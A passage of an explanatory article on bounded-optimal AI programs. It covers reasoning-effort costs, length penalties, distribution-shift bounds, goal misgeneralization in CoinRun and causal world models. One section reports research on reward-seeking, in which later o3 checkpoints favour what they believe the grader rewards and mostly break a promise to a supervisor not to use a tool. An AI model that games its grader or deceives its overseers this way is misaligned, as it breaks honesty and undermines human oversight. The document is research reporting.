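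Comparing the same model at different effort settings gives more direct evidence. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on mathematics, science, programming and computer-terminal tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, its highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as its lowest. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of such a programming task rose from \$0.27 at the lowest setting to \$1.24 at the highest. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works like a fixed multiplier on computation, whereas a good stopping rule would add little computation on easy tasks. Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

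GPT-5.6 Sol also seemed to fail some tasks because of higher effort, but this may have been due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 76 of 89 tasks at one effort setting and 73 at the next higher one, where it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. Each task ran only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

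*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks built to show this effect, but not on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high. When longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a shorter run is better even if tokens are free. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that making 50 hesitation words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", less likely to appear shortened reasoning by 12 to 23 percent without lowering accuracy. If the same machine can run the adjusted models, the original ones were not bounded-optimal for anyone who pays for tokens.

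### Giving up early and misdirected effort

*Underthinking* can mean stopping too soon or dropping a promising line of thought, and a model that does the second may still use many tokens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which wrong answers contained 225 percent more tokens and 418 percent more switches between lines of thought than correct ones.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is an example of the first kind. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, it quit before reaching the limit of 100 actions in all 27 of its failed episodes. In the harder version of the test, raising its effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the average number of completed tasks from 1.25 to 4.90, while the tokens per completed task hardly changed. Too little thinking can even increase the tokens used per completed task. In the same version, Claude Sonnet 5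 used 13,274 at low effort, the most of any setting, compared with 9,741 at medium effort.

*OckBench* (2025) found that models generally use more tokens on harder problems, and often still use many on problems they rarely solve. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and 21.5 percent accuracy, while a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and 67.5 percent. The smaller model's tokens are cheaper, but it used more than four times as many.

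In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed how many tokens such persistence can waste. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with points for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and nearly ignored the points. In one set of ten-question exams, the models spent 32 percent of their tokens on questions they had failed even when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. When told to plan, most models spread their effort more evenly but did not shift it towards the questions worth more points.

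Fan and colleagues also divided the budget equally and posed each question separately. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored higher this way, by 5 points on average. An equal split would probably have beaten the models' own division of the shared budget, though posing questions separately also removes any interference between problems. On five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher with the shared budget.

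### Training with a cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should carry out a computation only if the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the computation's cost. The difference is the *value of computation*, and the agent should act once no computation has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) turned this into a training method. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives its reward for a chain of reasoning $z$ on a question $x$ with the right answer $y$:

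$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. With $\gamma = 0.001$, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 justifies up to 1,386 tokens of reasoning, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 justifies only 54. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. But a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 also justifies 1,386 tokens, and it adds only three right answers per hundred questions. For a user who cares about the number of right answers, this reward encourages too much reasoning on questions the model will probably get wrong.

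A more common method is reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and penalizes length. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, compared a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version that had gone through such training:

| Mathematics test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy) | 88.7%, 1,219 tokens | 91.5%, 398 tokens |
| MATH-500 (medium) | 77.4%, 3,377 tokens | 85.6%, 1,096 tokens |
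| AIME (hard) | 48.0%, 9,873 tokens | 44.4%, 4,359 tokens |

On the first two tests, the trained version is better however users weigh accuracy against tokens, so the original fell short even for users who don't mind waiting. The original often finished its working in the answer, but the test method forced an answer as soon as the reasoning ended, which may explain part of the gain on MATH-500. On AIME, the original is better for users who value a correct answer at more than about 153,000 tokens.

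A model trained with a length penalty can still reason for longer than it needs to. Ehab and colleagues added a small network to such a model to decide after each paragraph whether to stop. On MATH-500, this shortened the model's reasoning by another 26 percent, to 807 tokens, at practically the same accuracy. The combined program belongs to the same program space only if the machine has room for the extra network.

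Ehab and colleagues train the network to stop when the current answer is worth at least as much as continuing. Confidence in the current answer isn't enough to decide this. For example, two unfinished solutions might each have a 5 percent chance of being right, but one needs 100 more tokens to reach the right answer, while the other would run for 20,000 more and fail. If a right answer is worth 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, continuing gains 0.94 in the first case and loses 2.05 in the second. A rule based on current confidence would treat both cases the same.

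The usual penalty also differs from a price per token because it applies only when the answer is right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard reward as $1 - \gamma n$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reports that adding such penalties naively often hurts performance. For a question with $k = 10{,}000$ and a price of 0.0001 per token, the model should answer at once, but the reward is highest at about 4,430 tokens, where the net value to the user is −0.085. Training with this reward could therefore encourage the long, fruitless reasoning seen on hard problems.

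Penalties can also cause other errors. According to *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026), penalizing only excess reasoning teaches a controller to stop early on questions it hasn't solved, so the paper's reward also penalizes wrong answers that leave part of the budget unused. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that penalizes length more on easy questions than on hard ones. This may help training, but a token costs the user the same on both, and a fixed penalty per token already makes longer reasoning worthwhile where it helps.

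If training rewards only right answers, there is no penalty for using tokens, and the best length in the example is unlimited. Training then favors stopping only when more reasoning would spoil the answer or exceed a length limit. It can therefore be expected to find the right stopping rule only if using tokens has some disadvantage, though this need not be a penalty per token. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), several problems share one hard token budget during training, so wasted tokens leave later problems unanswered, but useful reasoning is not penalized.

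### When the user's price is different

Even a perfect stopping rule is perfect for one price. In the example with $k = 1{,}000$, the two best lengths have these net values:

| Length | Value at $c = 0.0001$ | Value at $c = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,303 tokens | 0.670 | 0.877 |
| 4,605 tokens | 0.529 | 0.944 |

A model trained for the lower price has a shortfall of 0.14 for a user with the higher price, and a model trained for the higher price has a shortfall of 0.07 for a user with the lower one. Because the price is part of the performance measure, the same weights can be bounded-optimal for one user and not for another.

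Effort settings let one network balance accuracy against token use in different ways. The AI company Thinking Machines trained its 2026 model Inkling by varying both the effort level stated in the instructions and the penalty per token. Its reasoning also became terser and dropped grammatical words, although the reward didn't specify that style. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increased its average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. It also reports that GLM-5.3's score on a coding benchmark rose from 31.4 to 34.5 percent, while its output grew from about 50,000 to 75,000 tokens per task. For GLM-5.3, the increase is worthwhile only if solving one more task is worth more than about 800,000 tokens.

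The user still has to choose a setting before knowing how hard the task is. Sun and colleagues let models choose the setting from the task description, but their choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and switch to the highest if a check showed that the first attempt had failed. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 88.6 percent of tasks this way, compared with 83.0 percent when it always used the highest setting, and the cost was 17 percent lower. The difference is a minimum for how far always using the highest setting falls short of the best program the machine could run, but only if the machine includes a reliable checker, which many users don't have.

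The cost to a user also includes time spent waiting. Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average US wage of \$33.54 an hour. At 100 tokens per second, waiting for 1,000 tokens costs about 9 cents. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80 percent of the total cost. Waiting costs much less for someone who does other work in the meantime, so no single setting suits both kinds of user.

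*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the training needed to adapt a model to a new penalty on thinking time. A small network uses the model's internal values to predict whether the current answer is right, whether a later one will be, whether the final one will be, and whether the answer will stay the same. These predictions don't depend on the penalty, so when it changes, only the simple rule that uses them to decide when to stop needs adjusting. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method cut tokens by 41 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 51 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model, without loss of accuracy. For the larger model, covering five penalty levels took about one fifty-fifth of the time needed to train a separate stopping network for each.

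## Optimality for the training distribution and its failure under shift

A change in the mix of inputs can change the best program, even if the performance measure and the machine stay the same. The earlier machine has room for two answers out of four. Its inputs have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best program stores the answers to inputs 1 and 2 and scores 0.7. If the probabilities reverse to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, that program scores 0.3, while a program that stores the answers to inputs 3 and 4 scores 0.7. The original program's shortfall therefore rises from 0 to 0.4.

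### How far a shift can lower the score

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the *total variation distance*:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ is the amount of probability that has to move between inputs to turn $p$ into $q$. In the example, inputs 1 and 2 lose 0.3 and 0.1, and inputs 3 and 4 gain 0.1 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.4.

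Let $B$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest score that a program can get on one input. A program loses the most when all the moving probability leaves inputs where it gets the highest score and goes to inputs where it gets the lowest. Therefore, for any program $l$,

$$|V_q(l) - V_p(l)| \leq B \cdot \text{TV}(p, q)$$

where $V_p$ and $V_q$ are its values under the two distributions. With $B = 1$, the limit in the example is 0.4. The old program loses exactly that much, because it is right on both inputs that became rarer and wrong on both that became more common.

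The *regret* of the old program is its shortfall under the new distribution. Let $l_p$ be the best program for $p$ and $l_q$ the best for $q$. A limit on the regret follows from three inequalities:

1. $V_q(l_q) \leq V_p(l_q) + B \cdot \text{TV}$, because the shift can raise the value of $l_q$ by no more than this.
2. $V_p(l_q) \leq V_p(l_p)$, because $l_p$ is the best program for $p$.
3. $V_p(l_p) \leq V_q(l_p) + B \cdot \text{TV}$, because the shift can lower the value of $l_p$ by no more than this.

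Together they give

$$V_q(l_q) - V_q(l_p) \leq 2B \cdot \text{TV}(p, q)$$

In the example, the regret is 0.4, below the limit of 0.8, because the program for inputs 3 and 4 was 0.4 worse than the old program before the shift.

The regret reaches the limit when two programs tie in training. Suppose a machine has room for one answer, and its two inputs are equally common in training. Storing either answer scores 0.5. If input 2 then makes up 90 percent of the inputs in use, the total variation distance is again 0.4. A machine that stored the answer to input 1 now scores 0.1 instead of a possible 0.9, so its regret is 0.8.

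If the trained program has a shortfall of $\epsilon$ on the training distribution, its regret in use is at most $\epsilon + 2B \cdot \text{TV}$. This bound is useful when the shift is small. For example, suppose $B = 1$, 3 percent of requests are of a kind that never occurred in training, and the rest follow the training distribution. A program with a training shortfall of 0.02 then has a regret of at most 0.08 in use.

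The bound is much less useful for long inputs, because small changes in each part add up. Suppose the chance that a bit is 1 falls from 50 to 10 percent. The distance is 0.4 for a single bit but at least 0.98 for a sequence of 40 bits, since nearly all the new sequences have eight or fewer 1s and hardly any of the old ones do. The bound then allows almost any loss, including the failures of the brittle parity shortcuts.

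The bound also doesn't cover the usual loss of a language model, which grows without limit as the probability the model gave to the actual next token approaches zero. At a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. A judge can still apply the bound to a measure with a fixed range, such as the share of problems solved.

### Neglecting what rarely mattered

The training distribution can affect how a program handles a task even if the rule for the right answer never changes. Suppose a network has to judge whether a ball came from urn A or urn B. The correct odds are the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the ball, multiplied by the odds that its colour suggests. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 for A and the colour favours B by 4 to 1, the correct odds are 9 to 4 for A, a probability of 69 percent.

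Suppose the network is too small to use both numbers. If most training questions combine strong prior odds with uninformative colours, it does best by ignoring the colour and answering 90 percent. If the colours are usually informative and the prior odds are close to even, it does best by ignoring the prior odds. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have opposite biases, and each can be bounded-optimal for the questions it was trained on.

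Dasgupta and colleagues proposed an account of this kind for human judgement in 2020. In their model, how much an inference network with limited capacity neglects evidence depends on the queries it was trained on. Both this network and the urn network perform *amortized inference*: they learn one function from questions to answers instead of working out each answer separately. *Hybrid predictive coding* uses the term *amortization gap* for the performance lost because every case has to share the same parameters.

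A program can avoid some of this loss if it has time to work out unusual cases separately. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* compares amortized inference to a memorized mapping for the steps a system needs often. It predicts that slower, repeated inference will help most when the situation is novel, the input is ambiguous, or accuracy matters more than time and energy.

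Language models have a similar bias. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argue that the way to understand such a model is to look at the problem it had to solve in training, which consists of the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. One of their tests uses shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Although the decoding rule was the same for all messages, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was improbable.

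A program that decodes a cipher imprecisely gets the lowest loss on ordinary text by combining its reading of the cipher with how likely each word is in context. Suppose its reading favours the right word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common at that point in ordinary text. The combined odds then favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. The program will therefore make errors on a test with deliberately improbable answers that a program that ignored word frequencies would avoid.

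A program that decoded every letter exactly would not need word frequencies, so sensitivity to the probability of the answer suggests imprecise decoding. It doesn't show whether the architecture is incapable of exact decoding or training failed to find it. Writing out intermediate steps seems to help. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was much more accurate than earlier models, although it still did better when the answer was probable.

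McCoy and colleagues regard these results as weaknesses, but they also find it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can decode such messages at all.

### Programs that tie in training

With ciphers, the training distribution favours a program that uses word frequencies. In other cases, several programs have exactly the same expected score, so the distribution doesn't favour any one of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those predictors may behave very differently on other data.

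If two programs perform equally well on the training distribution itself, even unlimited data from it gives no reason to prefer one. Both have the same shortfall, and if that shortfall is zero, both are bounded-optimal. This differs from the ties that arise when a network has more parameters than numbers to fit, where more examples from the same distribution would show which program is better.

A well-known example comes from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but often missed the coin and ran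 on to the end of the level.

This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the end" lead to the same moves and the same reward, so even perfect training would not have distinguished between them. The shift bound gives no useful guarantee either, because levels with the coin elsewhere never occur in training, so the total variation distance is close to its maximum of 1.

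The agent misgeneralized less often when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original experiment and then varied where the coin could appear. Spreading it evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level in training was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere. So training only had to include enough levels on which the two goals led to different rewards, rather than cover every situation in the test.

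When several programs score equally well in training, the training procedure determines which one is selected, and the result is hard to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in a row, using more than 100 training sequences, and tested them in over 250 environments outside the training distribution. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalize. This could fit CoinRun, where the right-hand wall is larger than the coin, though the wall's size is only one possible explanation for the agent's behavior.

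### Seeking the grader's approval

Reinforcement learning for language models creates a more serious tie. An automatic *grader* scores the model's outputs, for example by running tests on its code. One program might do what its developers want, and another might work out what the grader rewards and do that. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, the two programs behave identically.

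Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward merely through habit isn't a reward-seeker. To distinguish the two, they changed a model's beliefs about the grader and measured whether its behaviour changed.

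One experiment used two copies of a model, each trained on invented documents such as articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer the opposite. For the other, the preferences were swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference, so the copies couldn't imitate behaviour from the documents. The users' preference was included because, if only the grader had a stated preference, a model whose goal was to help users might follow it on the assumption that users agreed.

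Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model had already done so.

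They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other authorities. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

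In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. An ordinary honesty test, with a grader that rewards honesty, would have made the late version look like an improvement.

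The evidence for an increase comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The increase was also weaker or uncertain on some coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents needed more work. The Olmo 3 result is still a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run has this effect.

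Whether a reward-seeking program is bounded-optimal depends on the performance measure. Suppose the grader is wrong on 2 percent of tasks, where it rewards something the developers don't want. A perfect reward-seeker earns the full reward, while a program that always does what the developers want earns 98 percent of it. The reward-seeker is therefore better if the measure is reward, but 2 percentage points worse if the measure is how often a program does what the developers want. The two programs would tie under a grader that made no mistakes, but under this one training favours the reward-seeker.

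If the grader is perfect, a reward-seeker and a program with the intended goal earn the same reward, however varied the training tasks are. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that varying the tasks, the usual cure for goal misgeneralization, would work here. In CoinRun, a program with the wrong goal loses some reward when the coin is moved, but a reward-seeker loses none on a new task if it correctly guesses what the grader will reward. The two programs behave differently only in use, when there is no grader or when the reward-seeker is wrong about what the grader rewards.

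More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each training step multiplies the strength of whatever strategy earned the reward by 1.01. A habit that works in one environment gets stronger only during training there, while a strategy that works everywhere gets stronger at every step. Let the general strategy start out a million times weaker than each habit, and divide 2,000 steps equally among the environments:

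| Environments | Steps that strengthen each habit | Steps that strengthen the general strategy | Final strength of the general strategy relative to a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 3 |

The total amount of training is the same in each row, but with four environments the general strategy wins. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

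Doing what the developers want also works across environments if the grader is accurate, so variety in training favours both this strategy and seeking the grader's approval over narrow habits. Which of the two prevails depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader is wrong. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test arguments like these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. *Inoculation prompting* may help by permitting, in the training instructions, the unwanted behaviour that the grader rewards. This narrows the reward gap between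 a model that follows its instructions and one that seeks the grader's approval.

### What low regret under many shifts requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that to perform well on many distributions rather than just one, an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment.

A causal model consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. It contains more than the correlations in the training data. A low barometer reading is correlated with rain, and this correlation is enough for a program that only predicts rain from ordinary observations. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of rain stays the same. An agent that is told about this should stop relying on the barometer, which requires knowing that the weather moves the needle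 and not the other way round.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision after observing some of the variables in its environment. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or changes its values according to some rule, and the agent may also face random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift, an observer who knows the utility function and sees the agent's choices under all of them can reconstruct the causal model, at least approximately. For small $\delta$, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and there is no error if the agent is optimal.

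The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it always has a utility of 0.6. Leaving it at home has a utility of 1 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The agent should therefore carry the umbrella once the chance of rain exceeds 0.4. The observer doesn't know the normal chance of rain, $p$, but can tell the agent that someone will make it rain with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then

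$$\lambda + (1 - \lambda)\,p$$

If the agent starts to carry the umbrella at $\lambda = 0.2$, then $0.2 + 0.8p = 0.4$, so $p = 0.25$. If the agent is allowed a regret of 0.05, it might switch at any point between $\lambda = 0.13$ and $\lambda = 0.27$, and the observer's estimate of $p$ would lie between 0.18 and 0.31. With more variables, the observer can also recover the arrows, because intervening on a cause changes its effects, while intervening on an effect does not change its cause.

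Richens and Everitt tested a reconstruction of this kind on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables and measured how its accuracy depends on the limit on regret. They also proved the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under these shifts.

The theorem depends on the following assumptions:

- The decision affects the utility directly, but not by changing the environment. Labelling an image meets this condition, while steering a robot through a building doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.
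- Some change in the environment changes the best decision. Otherwise a fixed response would always be enough.
- The agent copes with interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe.
- The environment isn't finely tuned to hide a cause. For example, a variable might change how widely the utility varies but never its average, in which case the agent's decisions reveal nothing about it.

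The result implies that if the training data don't determine the direction of causation, no learning procedure can guarantee low regret under all these shifts, however large the network or the dataset. For example, observations alone generally don't reveal whether the weather affects the barometer or the reverse. The learner needs interventions or extra assumptions about how the data arise.

Critics have focused on what it means for the agent to have learned a model. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theorem leaves open how the agent represents the causal model, and even whether it represents one at all. The reconstruction also requires unlimited exact answers about what the agent would do, which nobody could get from a real system. Richens and Everitt say more cautiously that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A long table with a good decision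 for each of many closely spaced values of $\lambda$ would qualify, although it contains no diagram and no explicit probability of rain. A network's robustness therefore doesn't show that it contains a circuit for each causal relation.

An older result has a similar weakness. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Nayebi (2026) points out in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* that Conant and Ashby's notion of a model can be trivial, because an agent may succeed on a simple task by always taking the same action. The second assumption in the list rules out such tasks.

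Later work covers agents whose actions change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows that an agent that performs well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an estimate of how its actions change the environment. An agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no such estimate. *Math for AI safety* notes that the error in the probabilities extracted from the agent shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals with $n$ steps, even if the agent usually fails. The proof covers only fully observable environments and agents that never choose at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the approach to random choices and to agents whose regret is low only on average.

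None of these theorems implies that a program that is bounded-optimal for one training distribution contains a causal model. If the barometer always works in training, a program that treats it as the cause of rain can have the best possible score. A causal model becomes necessary only when the program must also have low regret under interventions.

### Broader training and worst-case objectives

The usual remedy is to make the training distribution broader. In some cases this costs the program nothing. A CoinRun agent that goes to the coin is as good as any other when the coin is at the right end, so it can be the best program for both kinds of level. If the machine can run such a program, there is a simple guarantee. Let $w$ be the share of training that comes from the new distribution, and let $\epsilon$ be the shortfall on the whole mixture. Since the program can't beat the best one on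 either part, the regret on the new part is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{w}$$

For example, if 2 percent of the training levels have the coin in a random place and the agent loses at most 0.1 percent of the possible reward overall, it loses at most 5 percent on the random levels. If it loses 2 percent overall, it could fail on every random level. Including rare situations in training therefore helps only if training comes very close to the best program.

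In other cases no program is best for both distributions, because the machine has too little capacity. The four-input machine can store only two answers, so any answer it adds for the reversed distribution displaces one that was useful for the original. The table shows the score of every possible pair, with an equal mixture of the two distributions in the fourth column:

| Answers stored | Original | Reversed | Equal mixture | Worst case |
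|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3, 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the equal mixture, every input has a probability of 0.25, so all six pairs tie with a score of 0.5. Training on this broader distribution might return a robust program, or one that is the best for a single distribution and the worst for the other. A machine with room for all four answers would avoid this problem because one program would score 1 on both distributions.

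A *worst-case objective* chooses between the pairs by ranking programs by their lowest score over a stated set of distributions. It selects inputs 1 and 4 or inputs 2 and 3, since either pair scores 0.5 whether or not the distribution reverses. Under the original distribution, that is 0.2 less than the score from storing answers 1 and 2. If the chance of a reversal is 10 percent, storing answers 1 and 2 has an expected score of $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$, compared with 0.5 for the worst-case choice. Someone who can estimate how likely each shift is should usually weight the distributions accordingly. The worst-case objective is better when nobody can make that estimate, or when a single bad failure would be unacceptable.

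A worst-case objective can also fail if the set includes a third distribution made up entirely of inputs that the machine can't handle. Every program then has a worst-case score of 0, so the objective no longer ranks them. Minimizing the largest regret avoids this, because every program has zero regret on that distribution. But computing regret requires knowing the best achievable score for each distribution, and for a large network nobody knows that even for the training distribution.

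Both remedies require the developers to anticipate the shift, but an agent that keeps adapting in use can draw on the new inputs. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the game of that name, describes an agent that trained on ordinary levels and then kept learning on levels where the coin was in a different place. It received no information about rewards on the new levels, but it learned to go for the coin.

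## Agents that keep learning after deployment

The CoinRun agent that kept learning faced levels unlike those in its training, but continued learning can also help when the environment's rules never change. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for continued learning because their machine updates an internal state at every step. If the weights are part of that state, the program consists of a learning rule and the starting weights. A frozen network is then the special case in which the rule leaves the weights unchanged. On a machine that can run both kinds of program, the best program is at least as good as the best frozen network, and sometimes better.

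### Tracking and converging

A learner *converges* if it settles on one solution, and *tracks* if it keeps adjusting to recent experience. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even in a stationary environment, one whose rules stay the same. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the experiments in detail.

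In the first example, an agent wanders at random among 20 places, ten black and ten white, and sometimes looks at the colour of the place it is in. It has to predict which colour it will see, and its memory holds a single adjustable number. Over time it sees both colours equally often, so the best fixed prediction is 50 percent for each, with a loss of 0.69. But neighbouring places usually have the same colour, so the last colour seen is a good guide to the next.

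Suppose a simplified agent remembers only the last colour and gives a 90 percent probability to seeing it again. Its loss is 0.105 when the colour stays the same and 2.303 when it changes.

| Average number of looks before the colour changes | Loss of the tracking agent | Loss of the fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1.204 | 0.693 |

The last row is what independent coin flips would give, and there remembering the last colour only hurts performance. Tracking helps only if the agent is too small to represent its world and experiences close together in time resemble each other.

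Koop's agent adjusted its prediction by gradient steps. With the best step size, its loss was 0.10 when it looked on 80 percent of time steps, 0.24 when it looked on 50 percent, and 0.45 when it looked on 20 percent. With very small gradient steps, the loss approached 0.69. Very large gradient steps did worse than the fixed prediction because they pushed the agent's prediction to extremes that took many looks to reverse.

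A test on a saved copy would miss all of this, because a frozen copy of a learning agent is a different program. If someone freezes the simplified agent just after it has seen black, it predicts black with 90 percent probability everywhere and has an average loss of 1.204.

The second experiment used Go on a 5 × 5 board. Both agents estimated the chance of winning from patterns of stones. The converging agent learned from 250,000 games against itself before each match game. The tracking agent started every match game from scratch and simulated 10,000 games from the current position before each move. With patterns of up to 3 × 3 points, the tracking agent won 86.5 percent of the match games. It used 9.1 minutes of processor time per match game, while the converging agent's training took 22.2 minutes.

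If the time spent learning offline is not counted, as in Russell and Subramanian's theorem, the converging agent uses almost no computing time, while the tracking agent still uses 9.1 minutes during the game. The converging agent could have used that time to search ahead. So the result shows that tracking beats a fixed evaluation without search, but not that tracking is the best use of the time.

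### The big world hypothesis

Amii (2023), an artificial intelligence institute in Alberta, summarizes the *big world hypothesis* from a talk by Khurram Javed. The hypothesis is that for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the world is far more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. An agent therefore has to use an approximation, which Sutton thinks should suit the part of the world the agent is currently in.

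Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an optimization problem. The agent should maximize its long-run average reward,

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right],$$

subject to a limit on computation per time step. Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the lower limit covers cases in which the average never settles. This is close to the definition of $l_{\text{opt}}$, with average reward as the performance measure and a limit that covers learning as well as acting.

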